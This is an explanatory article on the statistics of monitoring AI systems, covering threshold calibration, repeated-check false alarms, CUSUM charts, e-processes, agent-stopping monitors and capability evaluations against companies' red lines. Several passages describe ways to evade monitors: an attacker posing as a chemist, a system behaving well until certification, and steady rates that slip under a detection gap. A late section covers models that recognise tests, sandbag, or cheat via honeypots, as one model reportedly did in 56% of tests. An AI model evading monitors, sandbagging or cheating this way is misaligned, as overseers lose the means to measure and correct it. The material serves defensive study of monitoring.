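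To find misses, the developer has to examine cases that raised no alarm. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) describes the simplest method, which is to label a random sample of them. Researchers labelled 1,000 random Bluesky posts and found 27 unsafe ones, a rate of 2.7% (95% interval about 1.8% to 3.9%). In this sample, human moderators' manual labels had a recall of zero, meaning they caught none of the posts they should have. Moderators mostly see posts that someone has reported.

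The same method is impractical for very rare harm. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a miss rate below 10% means that fewer than 1 in a million exchanges that raise no alarm are harmful. By the rule of three, showing this would take about three million reviews with no harmful exchange found, or 250,000 hours at five minutes each. A developer can reduce the work by sampling more heavily just below the threshold and weighting the results to correct for it. But the developer still has to sample some low-scoring exchanges, because an attack that completely fools the classifier will get a low score.

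### Separate thresholds for different groups

A single threshold can meet its target error rate on average but exceed it for a particular group of cases. In Gao's agent tests, one monitor had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks involving the messaging program Slack, where all of its false alarms occurred.

The alternative is to calibrate a threshold for each product or user group. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) did something similar for agents' tool calls, with different thresholds for different roles. On sets of tools not used in calibration, the separate thresholds stayed within their error limit in 19 of 24 conditions, compared with 12 and 14 for two single-threshold methods. This is encouraging, but the formal guarantee didn't extend to the new tools.

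Each group needs its own calibration cases. A developer with ten products and a 0.1% false-alarm limit would need at least 29,950 harmless cases, or 2,995 per product, to have 95% confidence that any given product meets the limit. Even then, the chance that at least one product exceeds its limit could be as high as 40%. To have 95% confidence in all ten at once, the developer would need about 5,300 cases per product.

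Equalizing false-alarm rates across groups of users can also weaken the monitoring of one group. Suppose chemists' harmless exchanges average 53 points on the hypothetical scale instead of 40. With the better classifier and a threshold of 73, about 2.3% of them trigger a false alarm, compared with 0.05% for other users. Raising the chemists' threshold to 86 would lower their rate to 0.05% but would raise the share of harmful exchanges missed among chemists from about 62% to 95%. An attacker could then get weaker monitoring by posing as a chemist, so the developer should verify who belongs to the group before raising its threshold.

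## What happens to the error rate when a monitor watches for months?

A calibrated threshold limits how often a monitor flags a harmless case. A developer who checks every week whether some behaviour has become more common also needs a limit over time, because each check is a new opportunity for a false alarm. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

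1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

and the developer should expect two or three.

Repeated checks raise the false alarm rate less when they share data. If each week the developer re-tests all the data collected since January, successive results are similar, and the chance of a false alarm by December is about a third. That chance keeps rising as long as testing continues, and a false alarm eventually becomes practically certain.

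Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured the effect on AI judges, which are models that grade other models' answers. A judge repeatedly scored a fixed set of answers that people had already graded. After every new score, a standard significance test at the 5% level checked whether the gap between judge and people had changed. Nothing had changed, but in streams of only about 240 scores each, the test raised an alarm on 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% from another. A sequential method of the kind explained below raised an alarm on 3%.

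### Twenty behaviours at once

The same arithmetic applies to monitoring several behaviours at once. With 20 independent behaviours and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% every week. Weekly checks over a year make 1,040 tests and produce about 52 false alarms.

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 20 tests below 5%, each test gets a limit of 0.25%. This works even if the behaviours are related, because the chance that at least one of several things happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances.

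The cost is lower power. The table follows a rise that a single test at the 5% level would catch 80% of the time.

| Tests sharing the 5% | Limit per test | Chance of catching the rise | Data per test needed to restore 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% | same amount |
| 20 | 0.25% | 37% | 2.2 times as much |
| 52 | 0.1% | 27% | 2.5 times as much |
| 1,040 | 0.005% | 8% | 3.6 times as much |

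Correcting for a thousand tests removes most of the statistical power if the developer can't collect more data. But the amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of tests, so a developer with millions of conversations can keep that power by grading fewer than four times as many conversations as a single test needs.

False-discovery control gives a weaker guarantee, a limit on the average share of alarms that are false. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, starts from each behaviour's p-value, the chance of a rise at least this large if nothing had changed. It sorts the 20 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.25%, the second with 0.5%, the third with 0.75% and so on. It then finds the last p-value below its limit and raises an alarm for that behaviour and all those before it. If the five smallest p-values are 0.1%, 0.4%, 0.6%, 0.9% and 3%,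 and the others are above 10%, Benjamini–Hochberg raises four alarms and Bonferroni raises one.

The gain depends on several behaviours getting worse together. If only one has changed, its p-value usually has to pass nearly the same limit as under Bonferroni. The standard procedure also requires the tests to be independent or related in certain ways, and a version that works for any relationship makes the limits for 20 tests 3.6 times as strict. The procedure doesn't solve the problem of repeated looks either. In a week when nothing has changed, every alarm is false, so the procedure allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, and over 52 such weeks the chance of at least one is again 93%.

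### Twelve channels and two healthy runs

A correction for multiple tests depends on an accurate error rate for each test. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, tried to detect damage to a small language model during further training, using five statistics of the model's internal activations. Each could signal damage by rising or falling, so there were ten tests. Training on the same eight examples repeatedly caused one kind of damage that raised a statistic people usually expect to fall, and a monitor that checked only for falls missed it completely.

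Wang trained three copies of the model normally, then split each into one healthy branch and three that received potentially damaging training. Wang set the thresholds using two healthy branches and tested them on the third, rotating which branch was held out. The combined monitor detected every kind of damage within 60 training steps, but it also raised a false alarm on all three held-out healthy branches, even though the thresholds were 12 to 20 standard deviations from normal. The healthy copies differed from one another by more than each fluctuated on its own, and two copies were too few to show how large those differences could be. A much simpler check, the model's prediction error on unseen text, raised no false alarms and was slower than the combined monitor in only one of nine comparisons.

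Wang simulated 12 independent channels of data with no damage in them, and set each channel's threshold so that it gave no false alarms on two calibration series. On new series, the channels' false-alarm rates ranged from 4% to 58%, and 98.5% of the time at least one channel gave a false alarm. Twelve independent channels with a false-alarm rate of about 30% each would give the same combined rate.

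Even a channel with a 50% false-alarm rate will stay quiet on two healthy series a quarter of the time. If ten tests share a 5% limit on false alarms equally, each would need a rate below 0.5%. Showing with 95% confidence that a test meets this limit takes 598 healthy runs without a false alarm, by the rule for zero events.

### Adding up small excesses

Strict limits on separate weekly checks waste information. Six slightly bad weeks in a row may be strong evidence of a change even if none of them would justify an alarm. A control chart called CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, combines them. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the formula for detecting a rise:

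Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + xₙ − k)

Here xₙ is this week's excess over the normal level, in standard deviations, and k is an allowance that the chart subtracts every week. The alarm sounds when S passes a level h. In normal weeks the allowance pulls S down, and the chart resets S to zero whenever it would go negative. The chart detects a lasting rise of a given size fastest when k is half that size.

Suppose a behaviour normally occurs about 100 times a week, with a standard deviation of 10, and the developer wants to detect a lasting rise to 110. Then k is 0.5. If the counts in six successive weeks exceed 100 by 0.4, 1.6, 0.9, 1.8, 1.1 and 1.4 standard deviations, the running sum is 0, 1.1, 1.5, 2.8, 3.4 and 4.3. With h at 3.5, the alarm sounds in the sixth week.

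Practitioners judge such a chart by the average time between false alarms and the average delay before it detects a real change. The next table compares the chart with a rule applied to each week separately. The alarm levels come from Bourazas, and the delays are for a lasting rise from 100 to 110.

| Average time between false alarms | CUSUM alarm level h | Average delay with CUSUM | Average delay with single weeks |
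|---|---|---|---|
| 50 weeks | 2.2 | 5 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 200 weeks | 3.5 | 7 weeks | 17 weeks |
| 1,000 weeks | 5.1 | 10 weeks | 55 weeks |

CUSUM's advantage is greatest when false alarms must be rare. The single-week rule detects a sudden jump to 130 slightly faster, so some practitioners run both. This produces more false alarms unless they raise both thresholds.

Even if false alarms are an average of 200 weeks apart, or nearly four years, the chance of one in the first year is about 23% because the intervals vary widely. Lowering that chance to 5% requires an average of roughly 1,000 weeks between false alarms, which adds three weeks to the detection delay. A CUSUM chart that runs indefinitely will eventually raise a false alarm at any threshold.

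### Evidence that anyone can check at any time

An e-process offers a limit on false alarms that never expires. It keeps a running measure of evidence that starts at 1 and is multiplied by a new factor after every case. Suppose a developer tolerates a behaviour in 0.1% of cases and wants to know if the rate has risen to 0.5%. Each factor is the probability of what happened at the higher rate, divided by its probability at the tolerated rate:

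- if the behaviour occurs, 0.005 / 0.001 = 5
- if it doesn't, 0.995 / 0.999 ≈ 0.996

The alarm sounds when the evidence reaches 20. After 200 cases with two events, the evidence is 5² × 0.996¹⁹⁸, or about 11, so the alarm has sounded only if the evidence reached 20 earlier. With three events, the evidence is about 57, so the alarm has sounded.

The false-alarm limit follows from an argument about betting. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and multiplies it by these factors. If the true rate is 0.1%, the average factor is 0.001 × 5 + 0.999 × 0.996 = 1, so the bets are fair and no way of deciding when to quit can raise the gambler's average above $1. If the gambler quits on reaching $20, at most one gambler in 20 can get there, since otherwise the average would be higher. This is Ville's inequality:

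P(the evidence ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

An alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever sounding while the rate stays at or below 0.1%, no matter how long the developer watches or why it decides to look. In this example the actual chance is only about 2.9%, because an event usually pushes the evidence well past 20. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) points out that ordinary p-values and confidence intervals, by contrast, lose their guarantees when the data influence the decision to stop.

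This freedom reduces the test's power somewhat. A single test planned in advance for exactly 200 cases would have fired at two events, which chance alone would produce less than 2% of the time. If the true rate is 0.5% from the start, the e-process needs about 900 cases on average to raise an alarm. To monitor 20 behaviours with a Bonferroni correction, the developer would raise the alarm level from 20 to 400, which roughly doubles that delay.

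A long good record causes a bigger delay. After 10,000 cases at the tolerated rate, the evidence has typically shrunk to less than a billionth of its starting value. If the rate then rises to 0.5%, the alarm takes almost 7,000 more cases to go off. A CUSUM chart for these two rates adds up the logarithms of the same factors, but it avoids this delay because it keeps resetting to zero. A developer can also restart the e-process every month, but each restart brings a new 5% chance of a false alarm. So the developer has to choose between a lifetime limit on false alarms and a quick response to changes that come late.

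### Stopping an agent partway through a task

E-valuator, which Sadhuka and colleagues first released in December 2025, applies these ideas to single agent runs. Another model, the verifier, scores each of the agent's actions. After every action, E-valuator uses the scores to test whether the run is heading for failure and should stop. A false alarm stops a run that would have succeeded.

E-valuator needs past runs with known outcomes. It uses some of them to estimate, at each step, how much more likely the scores so far are in a failing run than in a successful one. This ratio serves as the evidence. If the ratio were exact, the threshold could come from Ville's inequality. Because it is an estimate, E-valuator records the highest ratio in each of the remaining successful runs and sets the threshold from those, with the same kind of 95% guarantee used to calibrate a single threshold.

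Sadhuka and colleagues tested it on six sets of mathematics problems and factual questions, with three agents. It stayed within its false-alarm limit on all six. A threshold based on Ville's inequality exceeded the limit on four, which shows that the correction for estimation error was necessary. The methods compared as follows on one set of questions that require combining several facts, with a limit of 40%.

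| Rule | False alarms | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score, taken at face value | 60% | 84% |
| Verifier's score with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

On a set of mathematics problems, stopping runs early when they seemed likely to fail cut the text the agent generated by 16% but lowered accuracy from 57% to 49%. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how serious a wrong or missing answer is.

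When Schirmer and colleagues later tested E-valuator, one version exceeded its limit at 5% and 10% with the weaker of two models. It was also slower than a simple threshold in those tests, whereas Sadhuka's team had found it faster. The two teams measured speed differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Schirmer's team averaged the delay only over the failures each monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches difficult cases late in a run will look slower.

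E-valuator's guarantee covers all the steps of one run, but not all the runs in a month. With a 1% false-alarm limit and 1,000 successful runs a day, E-valuator could still stop ten of them daily. To detect that an agent has started failing more often, the developer needs a second test that combines evidence across runs.

### When cases come in clusters

Both CUSUM's averages and Ville's inequality depend on assumptions about how the data behave when nothing is wrong. The standard CUSUM tables assume independent observations. Bourazas shows that if half of each week's deviation carries over to the next, a chart designed to give a false alarm every 200 weeks on average gives one every 38 weeks. AI monitoring data could easily have this kind of carryover, since the same users return, news events prompt similar questions, and OpenAI's figures showed rates that varied from week to week under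 one model.

The e-process above requires the chance of an event to be at most 0.1% for each case, given everything that came before, so a long-run average of 0.1% isn't enough. Suppose events come in groups of three because the few people who cause one usually try again immediately. The average is still 0.1%, but the chance of a false alarm rises above 20%, because a single group within the first 450 or so cases is enough to trigger one. Counting users instead of exchanges would largely solve this.

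Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, found a more extreme failure in software that forecasts quantities such as electricity use and traffic. Their monitor used a relative of the e-process with a 5% limit, and each alarm made the forecasting system adapt faster. The monitor raised an alarm in all 135 runs on real data that nobody had tampered with, although the limit would allow alarms in only about seven. On artificial scores with no pattern over time, the same monitor raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs, so the error wasn't in its formula.

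The real data may have contained genuine changes, so some of the alarms may have been correct. But Han and Qu also ran the whole system on artificial data without any drift, and all 60 runs raised an alarm. The system kept adjusting itself, and this alone created patterns in the scores. During one difficult episode, the response to the alarms made the forecasting error about 12 times as large as it would have been without the monitor.

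A developer can check for this problem by running the complete monitor, including its automatic responses, on data from past periods that people have already reviewed, and counting the alarms. It is much better to find the problem this way than after the monitor has begun suspending accounts.

### Slow change and moving baselines

Suppose a behaviour becomes 1% more common every week. After a year its rate is 68% higher, but each week's rate is only 4% above the rate four weeks earlier. A trigger that fires when the rate rises 25% over the previous month will never fire, however much data it has. If it compares each week with January instead, it will fire in about the 23rd week.

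A fixed baseline, by contrast, will eventually produce alarms about changes that everyone wanted, because users find new uses for a model and developers add features. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated groups of AI agents that learn from one another while the correct answers to some questions change. Normal learning set off repeated alarms when the limits were fixed early in the simulation. With limits based on the most recent 200 time steps, these false alarms largely disappeared, but the limits also shifted with slow deterioration, so the monitor often failed to flag it. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off.

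A developer could use a moving baseline to detect sudden changes and a fixed one to detect slow changes. After each alarm from the fixed baseline, a person would decide whether to accept the new level as normal, so that baseline would change only after someone had looked at the reason.

If an AI judge supplies the scores, an update to the judge may also look like a change in the monitored model. To detect this, Li has the current judge keep regrading a fixed set of human-labeled answers. Changes to the monitored model can't affect those answers, so a shift in their scores must come from the judge. Li tested this by switching to a version of the judge that scored slightly more generously. Regrading one of 200 fixed answers after every fifth new item revealed the switch in 60 of 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other. Regrading one of 50 fixed answers after every 20 new items revealed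 it in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

### Opponents who respond to the monitor

People who want to misuse a model may change their behaviour in response to the monitor. Guarantees about false alarms still hold, but miss rates measured on earlier attacks may no longer apply.

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, works out how much a sequential test can still promise. The first case is a test that certifies a system and then ends. It guarantees that a system whose rate of harmful events stays above a chosen level throughout the assessment has only a small chance of passing. That guarantee remains true against an adaptive opponent, but it covers only the assessment. If behaviour is indistinguishable from harmless until certification and worse afterwards, the expected number of extra harmful events is

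(later tasks) × (rise in the event rate) × (chance of certification)

With 1,000 later tasks, a rise from 1% to 10% and a 95% chance of certification, this is about 86 events. A stricter test can lower this number only if it also certifies fewer harmless systems.

Continued monitoring can lower the error rate if an alarm permanently stops the system, but this depends on which rates the monitor tests. When the e-process compares a tolerated rate of 0.1% with an alternative of 0.5%, its evidence shrinks on average at any steady rate below about 0.25%. A behaviour could therefore occur at twice the tolerated rate indefinitely and probably never trigger an alarm. Singh shows that every monitor with a single alternative rate has such a gap, and closes it by dividing the initial stake among many alternatives and adding up the results. The false-alarm limit still holds, but each alternative starts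 with a smaller stake, so detecting any particular rate takes longer.

For this mixture, Singh proves a limit on how far harmful events can exceed the tolerated number before the system stops, even if the opponent knows the rule and sees the current evidence. The limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so it shrinks as a share of them. At a tolerated rate of 10% and a 5% false-alarm limit, the excess is at most about 23 events in 100 tasks (23%), 79 in 1,000 (7.9%) and 270 in 10,000 (2.7%).

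In 48 simulated deployments of 24 banking tasks each, the mixture monitor reduced security violations from 12.0 to 3.8 per deployment against an opponent with this knowledge. Stopping early accounted for part of the reduction, since the agents completed only about half the tasks, but violations per completed task also fell from 50% to 31%. The monitor raised no alarms in 48 deployments without an opponent, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 6%.

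The proven limit is much less useful for rare behaviour. With a tolerated rate of 0.1% and a million tasks, it allows about 11,500 harmful events on top of the 1,000 that the developer tolerates. The monitor may do far better in practice, but the proof doesn't show it. The limit also counts all harmful events equally, including the one that sets off the alarm, so it offers little protection when a single event would be a catastrophe.

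## How reliably can an evaluation tell that a model has crossed a red line?

If a single event could be a catastrophe, a developer has to test beforehand whether a model has crossed a red line, instead of waiting for a monitor to count events. Like any other trigger, such a test can raise false alarms and miss real dangers. But it is run a few times a year rather than millions of times a day, so the developer can't learn its error rate from experience.

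### Red lines that measure different things

The companies' red lines for cybersecurity differ in kind as well as in strictness.

| Company | Version | Cybersecurity red line |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | None |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| OpenAI, High | April 2025 | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
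| OpenAI, Critical | April 2025 | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |

Anterola and colleagues point out that DeepMind's line concerns an outcome, while OpenAI's concern what the model can do. One model could therefore cross OpenAI's High line without crossing DeepMind's. In 2025, Anthropic listed cyberattacks as a risk whose threshold it had not yet worked out, and it dropped the category in February 2026. It still tests for hacking skill and restricted Fable 5's answers on cybersecurity, but its policy doesn't require such restrictions at any particular level of skill.

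The four thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cover other dangers. Two concern AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical and biological weapons, or replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. The other two concern systems that could sabotage high-stakes work and systems that automate or greatly speed up research.

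OpenAI's red lines come from its Preparedness Framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework "the foundation" of its approach. In August, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework.

Words such as "many", "severe" and "significantly" leave a lot to the judgment of whoever reads the test results. Some developers use numbers instead. According to Jackson and colleagues, the AI company Magic's Critical line includes cutting an expert attacker's cost of finding new vulnerabilities at least tenfold. That would be hard to measure, but evaluators would at least be estimating the same quantity.

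### From the wording to a decision

OpenAI's assessment of its model Astra, described in *Path to Astra* (2026), shows how a developer can decide whether a model has crossed a threshold defined in words. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI then built a newer test from 20 serious vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Finally, experts had Astra work on a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system, and it found unknown flaws in both. It combined the browser flaws into an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

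The experts' tests are the strongest part of this evidence because the Critical line concerns unknown flaws in real systems, while ExploitBench uses known ones. But one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" systems, so someone had to judge that they could represent the others. The announcement gives no score at which Astra would have counted as Critical and no estimate of how often such an assessment would be wrong.

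Anthropic acknowledges the same gap, saying it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Instead, staff write a risk report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision.

The problem goes well beyond these companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The scores are partly subjective, predate Anthropic's current policy, and measure companies' written commitments rather than their practice. Still, a company that has not defined how much risk it accepts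 has little basis for deciding how often its test may miss a dangerous model.

The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly argues that the framework's sections on safeguards aren't much of a commitment because they don't specify a level of assurance.

### Forty tasks and a line at 50%

Anyone can calculate the error rate of a fixed rule. Suppose a developer sets its red line at a true success rate of 50% on a certain kind of hacking task, where the true rate is the share of tasks a model would solve if it attempted an unlimited number of them. The developer tests each model on 40 tasks.

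An alarm set at 20 successes, the obvious threshold, misses a model exactly at the red line about 44% of the time. Such a model scores exactly 20 only 12.5% of the time, and its other scores fall equally above and below 20.

To miss a model at the red line no more than 5% of the time, the developer needs to set the alert line at 15 successes. Such a model scores 14 or fewer 4% of the time. With the alert line at 16, the developer would miss it 8% of the time.

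| True success rate | Alarm at 20 or more | Alarm at 15 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 0.6% | 19% |
| 40% | 13% | 68% |
| 50% (red line) | 56% | 96% |
| 60% | 93% | 99.9% |
| 70% | 99.8% | above 99.9% |

Each column is an operating curve, which gives the chance of an alarm at every level of true ability for one fixed threshold. This is more useful here than the ROC curve described earlier, which covers every threshold but only two fixed groups, because nobody knows in advance how capable the next model will be.

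Lowering the alert line to 15 increases false alarms, to 68% of models whose true rate is 40% and 19% of those at 30%. Only a longer test makes the curve steeper. With 400 tasks and an alert line at 184, the test misses a model at the red line about 5% of the time and gives a false alarm for fewer than 1% of models at 40%. About 270 tasks would be enough to keep both error rates at 5%.

An alarm at 40% may still be useful, because safeguards take time to build. If each new model gains about ten percentage points, a model at 40% will be followed by one that reaches the red line. A developer that tests rarely, or whose models improve quickly, should want that early warning.

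### Who has to prove what

A model that solves 18 of the 40 tasks has an observed rate of 45%, with a 95% interval from about 31% to 60%. The developer has not shown whether the model is over or under the line, so the next step depends on who has the burden of proof.

As in the earlier trial with volunteers, the developer can require proof of danger before it acts, or proof of safety before it decides not to act. If it requires proof of danger, it acts only when a model at the red line would score at least as high as the tested model less than 5% of the time. If it requires proof of safety, it acts unless a model at the red line would score as low as the tested model, or lower, less than 5% of the time.

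| Successes out of 40 | Act if danger is shown | Act unless danger is ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 14 | No action | No action |
| 15 to 25 | No action | Action |
| 26 to 40 | Action | Action |

A model exactly at the line scores between 15 and 25, the range where the two rules disagree, about 92% of the time, so the outcome for such a model nearly always depends on the burden of proof. The rule that requires proof of danger misses 68% of models with a true rate of 60%, and the rule that requires proof of safety acts on 68% of models with a true rate of 40%. A larger test narrows the disputed range. With 400 tasks, it runs from 184 to 216 successes, or 46% to 54%.

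Anthropic acted on an uncertain result of this kind on May 22, 2025, when it activated stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections under its policy at the time. It had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold for them but, unlike with earlier models, it could not clearly rule this out.

The decision followed from the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect that month, which allowed the weaker ASL-2 safeguards only for a model "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. A model close to the threshold was therefore treated as if it had crossed it. Anthropic didn't define "sufficiently" with a number, so the size of the margin was a matter of judgment.

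OpenAI took the same approach when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), it paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. It concluded that Astra was Critical more than three weeks later. If it had waited for proof, the model would have spent those weeks under weaker controls.

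OpenAI applies the same principle to single alarms. When its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary during training or testing, they page the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

How much the burden of proof matters depends on what a developer must do if it can't meet it. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Its current policy still places the burden on developers, recommending that they make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold. But Anthropic now presents this as advice for the whole industry and writes that it can't commit to following it alone, because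 less careful competitors might then take the lead. It does commit to delay if it has a clear lead over its competitors.

### An estimate of 1.97 against a line of 2

Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a number, which makes it a useful example of how a close result is handled. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal pace, automation is a plausible cause, and even faster progress seems likely to follow.

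Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one. In the policy's example, models normally improve each year as much as they would from a ninefold increase in computing, so at double the pace they would improve as much as from an 81-fold increase. The normal pace is what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. The new pace must also be double the fastest pace Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

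According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic reported in August an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration and that Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not.

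An estimate of 1.97 is too uncertain to show whether the true value is above 2. The factor is a ratio to a baseline, the normal pace without AI, which has to be estimated because nobody can rerun the past few years without it. If the normal pace was 10% slower than estimated, the factor would be 2.19, and if it was 10% faster, 1.79.

On November 10, Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had determined that the threshold was met, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. Both can be true because the assessment covered a single model, while the determination in the filing was about a trend.

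Acting on an expected doubling is sensible because a trigger that required an observed doubling would always fire late. By the time benchmark results confirm that progress has sped up, the research behind it has already happened. But outsiders can't check a forecast the way they can check a score, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic's redactions prevented it from discussing. Anthropic could give its forecasts to an outside reviewer, who would later publish how accurate they were. After several rounds, readers would have some idea of how often such a trigger fires without cause.

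### When forty tasks count for fewer

The error rates for the 40-task test are based on the assumption that, for a model of a given overall ability, success on one task is independent of success on another. But real tasks often come in related groups. If the 40 tasks involve eight programs, with five tasks each, a model may solve all five tasks for a program it understands and none for a program it doesn't.

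Statisticians express the loss of information as

effective number of tasks = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of tasks, m is the number in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. If ρ is 0.5, the 40 tasks hold about as much information as 13 independent ones. The alert line at 15 then misses a model at the red line about 16% of the time instead of 4%. To bring this back below 5%, the developer would have to lower the alert line to 11, where it would fire for more than 60% of models with a true rate of 30%.

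OpenAI's newer test of Astra has this weakness, since all 20 vulnerabilities are in V8. It may measure skill with V8 quite well, but it is weaker evidence about hacking in general than a test with 20 vulnerabilities in 20 different programs would be.

Repeating the same tasks can add little or no information about how a model would perform on similar ones. If a model always solves the same 20 of 40 tasks and always fails the rest, ten runs produce 400 results, but the standard error stays at about 8 percentage points. If the model instead has a 50% chance of solving each task on every run, ten runs cut the standard error to 2.5 points. A developer can tell which case is closer by comparing results on the same task across runs, and should calculate its error rate from the number of independent tasks rather than the number of results.

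Graders can be wrong too. Suppose an automated grader rejects 10% of real successes and accepts 2% of failures. A model that truly succeeds 50% of the time will appear to succeed 46% of the time, and the alert line at 15 will miss it about 11% of the time. Adding tasks doesn't remove this error, because the grader makes the same kinds of mistake on every test. Checking a sample of its verdicts by hand would show how large the error is.

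### Weak elicitation

To elicit a capability, evaluators give the model the tools, instructions and time it needs to perform at its best. If they don't, the results reflect the test set-up as much as the model.

Suppose a model can solve 50% of the tasks but refuses to attempt 30% of them because its developer has trained it to be careful. Its score will average 35%, and the alert line at 15 will miss it 57% of the time. Adding tasks makes this worse because a larger test measures the lowered score more precisely. In the 400-task test, where the alert line is 184 (46%), the alarm will almost never sound.

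A capability test that counts refusals as failures can make a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI avoided at least part of this problem by reporting Astra's results with the access it gives to people doing defensive security work, rather than with its ordinary settings. The two settings could give very different results. On OpenAI's set of attempts to trick a model into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%, so counting refusals as failures could make Astra look less capable at hacking than Sol.

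The result of an evaluation also depends on the number of attempts allowed. A model that solves a task on 7% of attempts usually looks harmless in a test that allows one try, but an attacker who can try ten times will succeed about 52% of the time if the attempts are independent. A red line that refers to what a model "can" do should therefore specify the number of attempts, the amount of computing and the tools allowed.

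### Saturated and leaked tests

A perfect score sets only a lower limit on a model's ability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, and a much stronger successor would get the same score. When every model scores zero, the test sets only an upper limit on their ability. By the rule of three, a model with 0 successes in 40 independent tasks could still have a true success rate as high as about 7%.

OpenAI also worried about contamination, which occurs when the test answers appear in a model's training data. Contamination inflates the score and so causes false alarms, while weak elicitation causes misses. A developer can't assume that the two errors will cancel out.

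The replacement test used vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, which Astra was less likely to have seen. Astra still achieved much higher success rates than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. These results are hard to explain by memorisation. But recent material is scarce, so such tests are small. With 20 independent tasks, the standard error for a model with a success rate near 50% is 11 percentage points.

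### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better during the test, or it may sandbag, which means deliberately performing worse on a test of dangerous skills. Anthropic's policy warns that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

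A test that OpenAI built after the break-in at Hugging Face illustrates the difficulty. It used the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the break-in and added "honeypots", tempting targets that an agent would attack only to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, went after the honeypots in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none.

Astra left the honeypots alone, which supports OpenAI's view that it is the company's most aligned model so far, but a model that recognised the honeypots as tests would have done the same. Suppose a model cheats 10% of the time unless it recognises that it is being tested, and it recognises 80% of tests. It would cheat in only 2% of tests, and the chance of seeing no cheating in 100 independent tests would be 13%. If it recognised none of the tests, that chance would be less than 1 in 30,000.

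If a model can recognise a honeypot as a test, adding more of the same design won't help, because it could recognise those too. Tests that closely resemble real work are better, as is comparing test results with what monitors find after release. To check whether a model is hiding a capability, evaluators can briefly train it on similar tasks. If its score then rises far more than such brief training could explain, it was probably holding back.

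### Choosing the test after seeing the score

A developer usually has several tests that could inform a decision. Suppose it runs ten independent tests of 40 tasks each on a model exactly at the red line. With the alert line at 15, each test misses the model 4% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the ten misses it is 34%. If the developer decides afterwards that whichever test missed the model was the most relevant, the real miss rate is about eight times the stated one.

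A developer that acted on any alarm from the ten would almost never miss a model at the line, but would also act on 88% of models with a true rate of 30%. Either choice may be defensible, but nobody can calculate an error rate unless the developer chooses before seeing the results.

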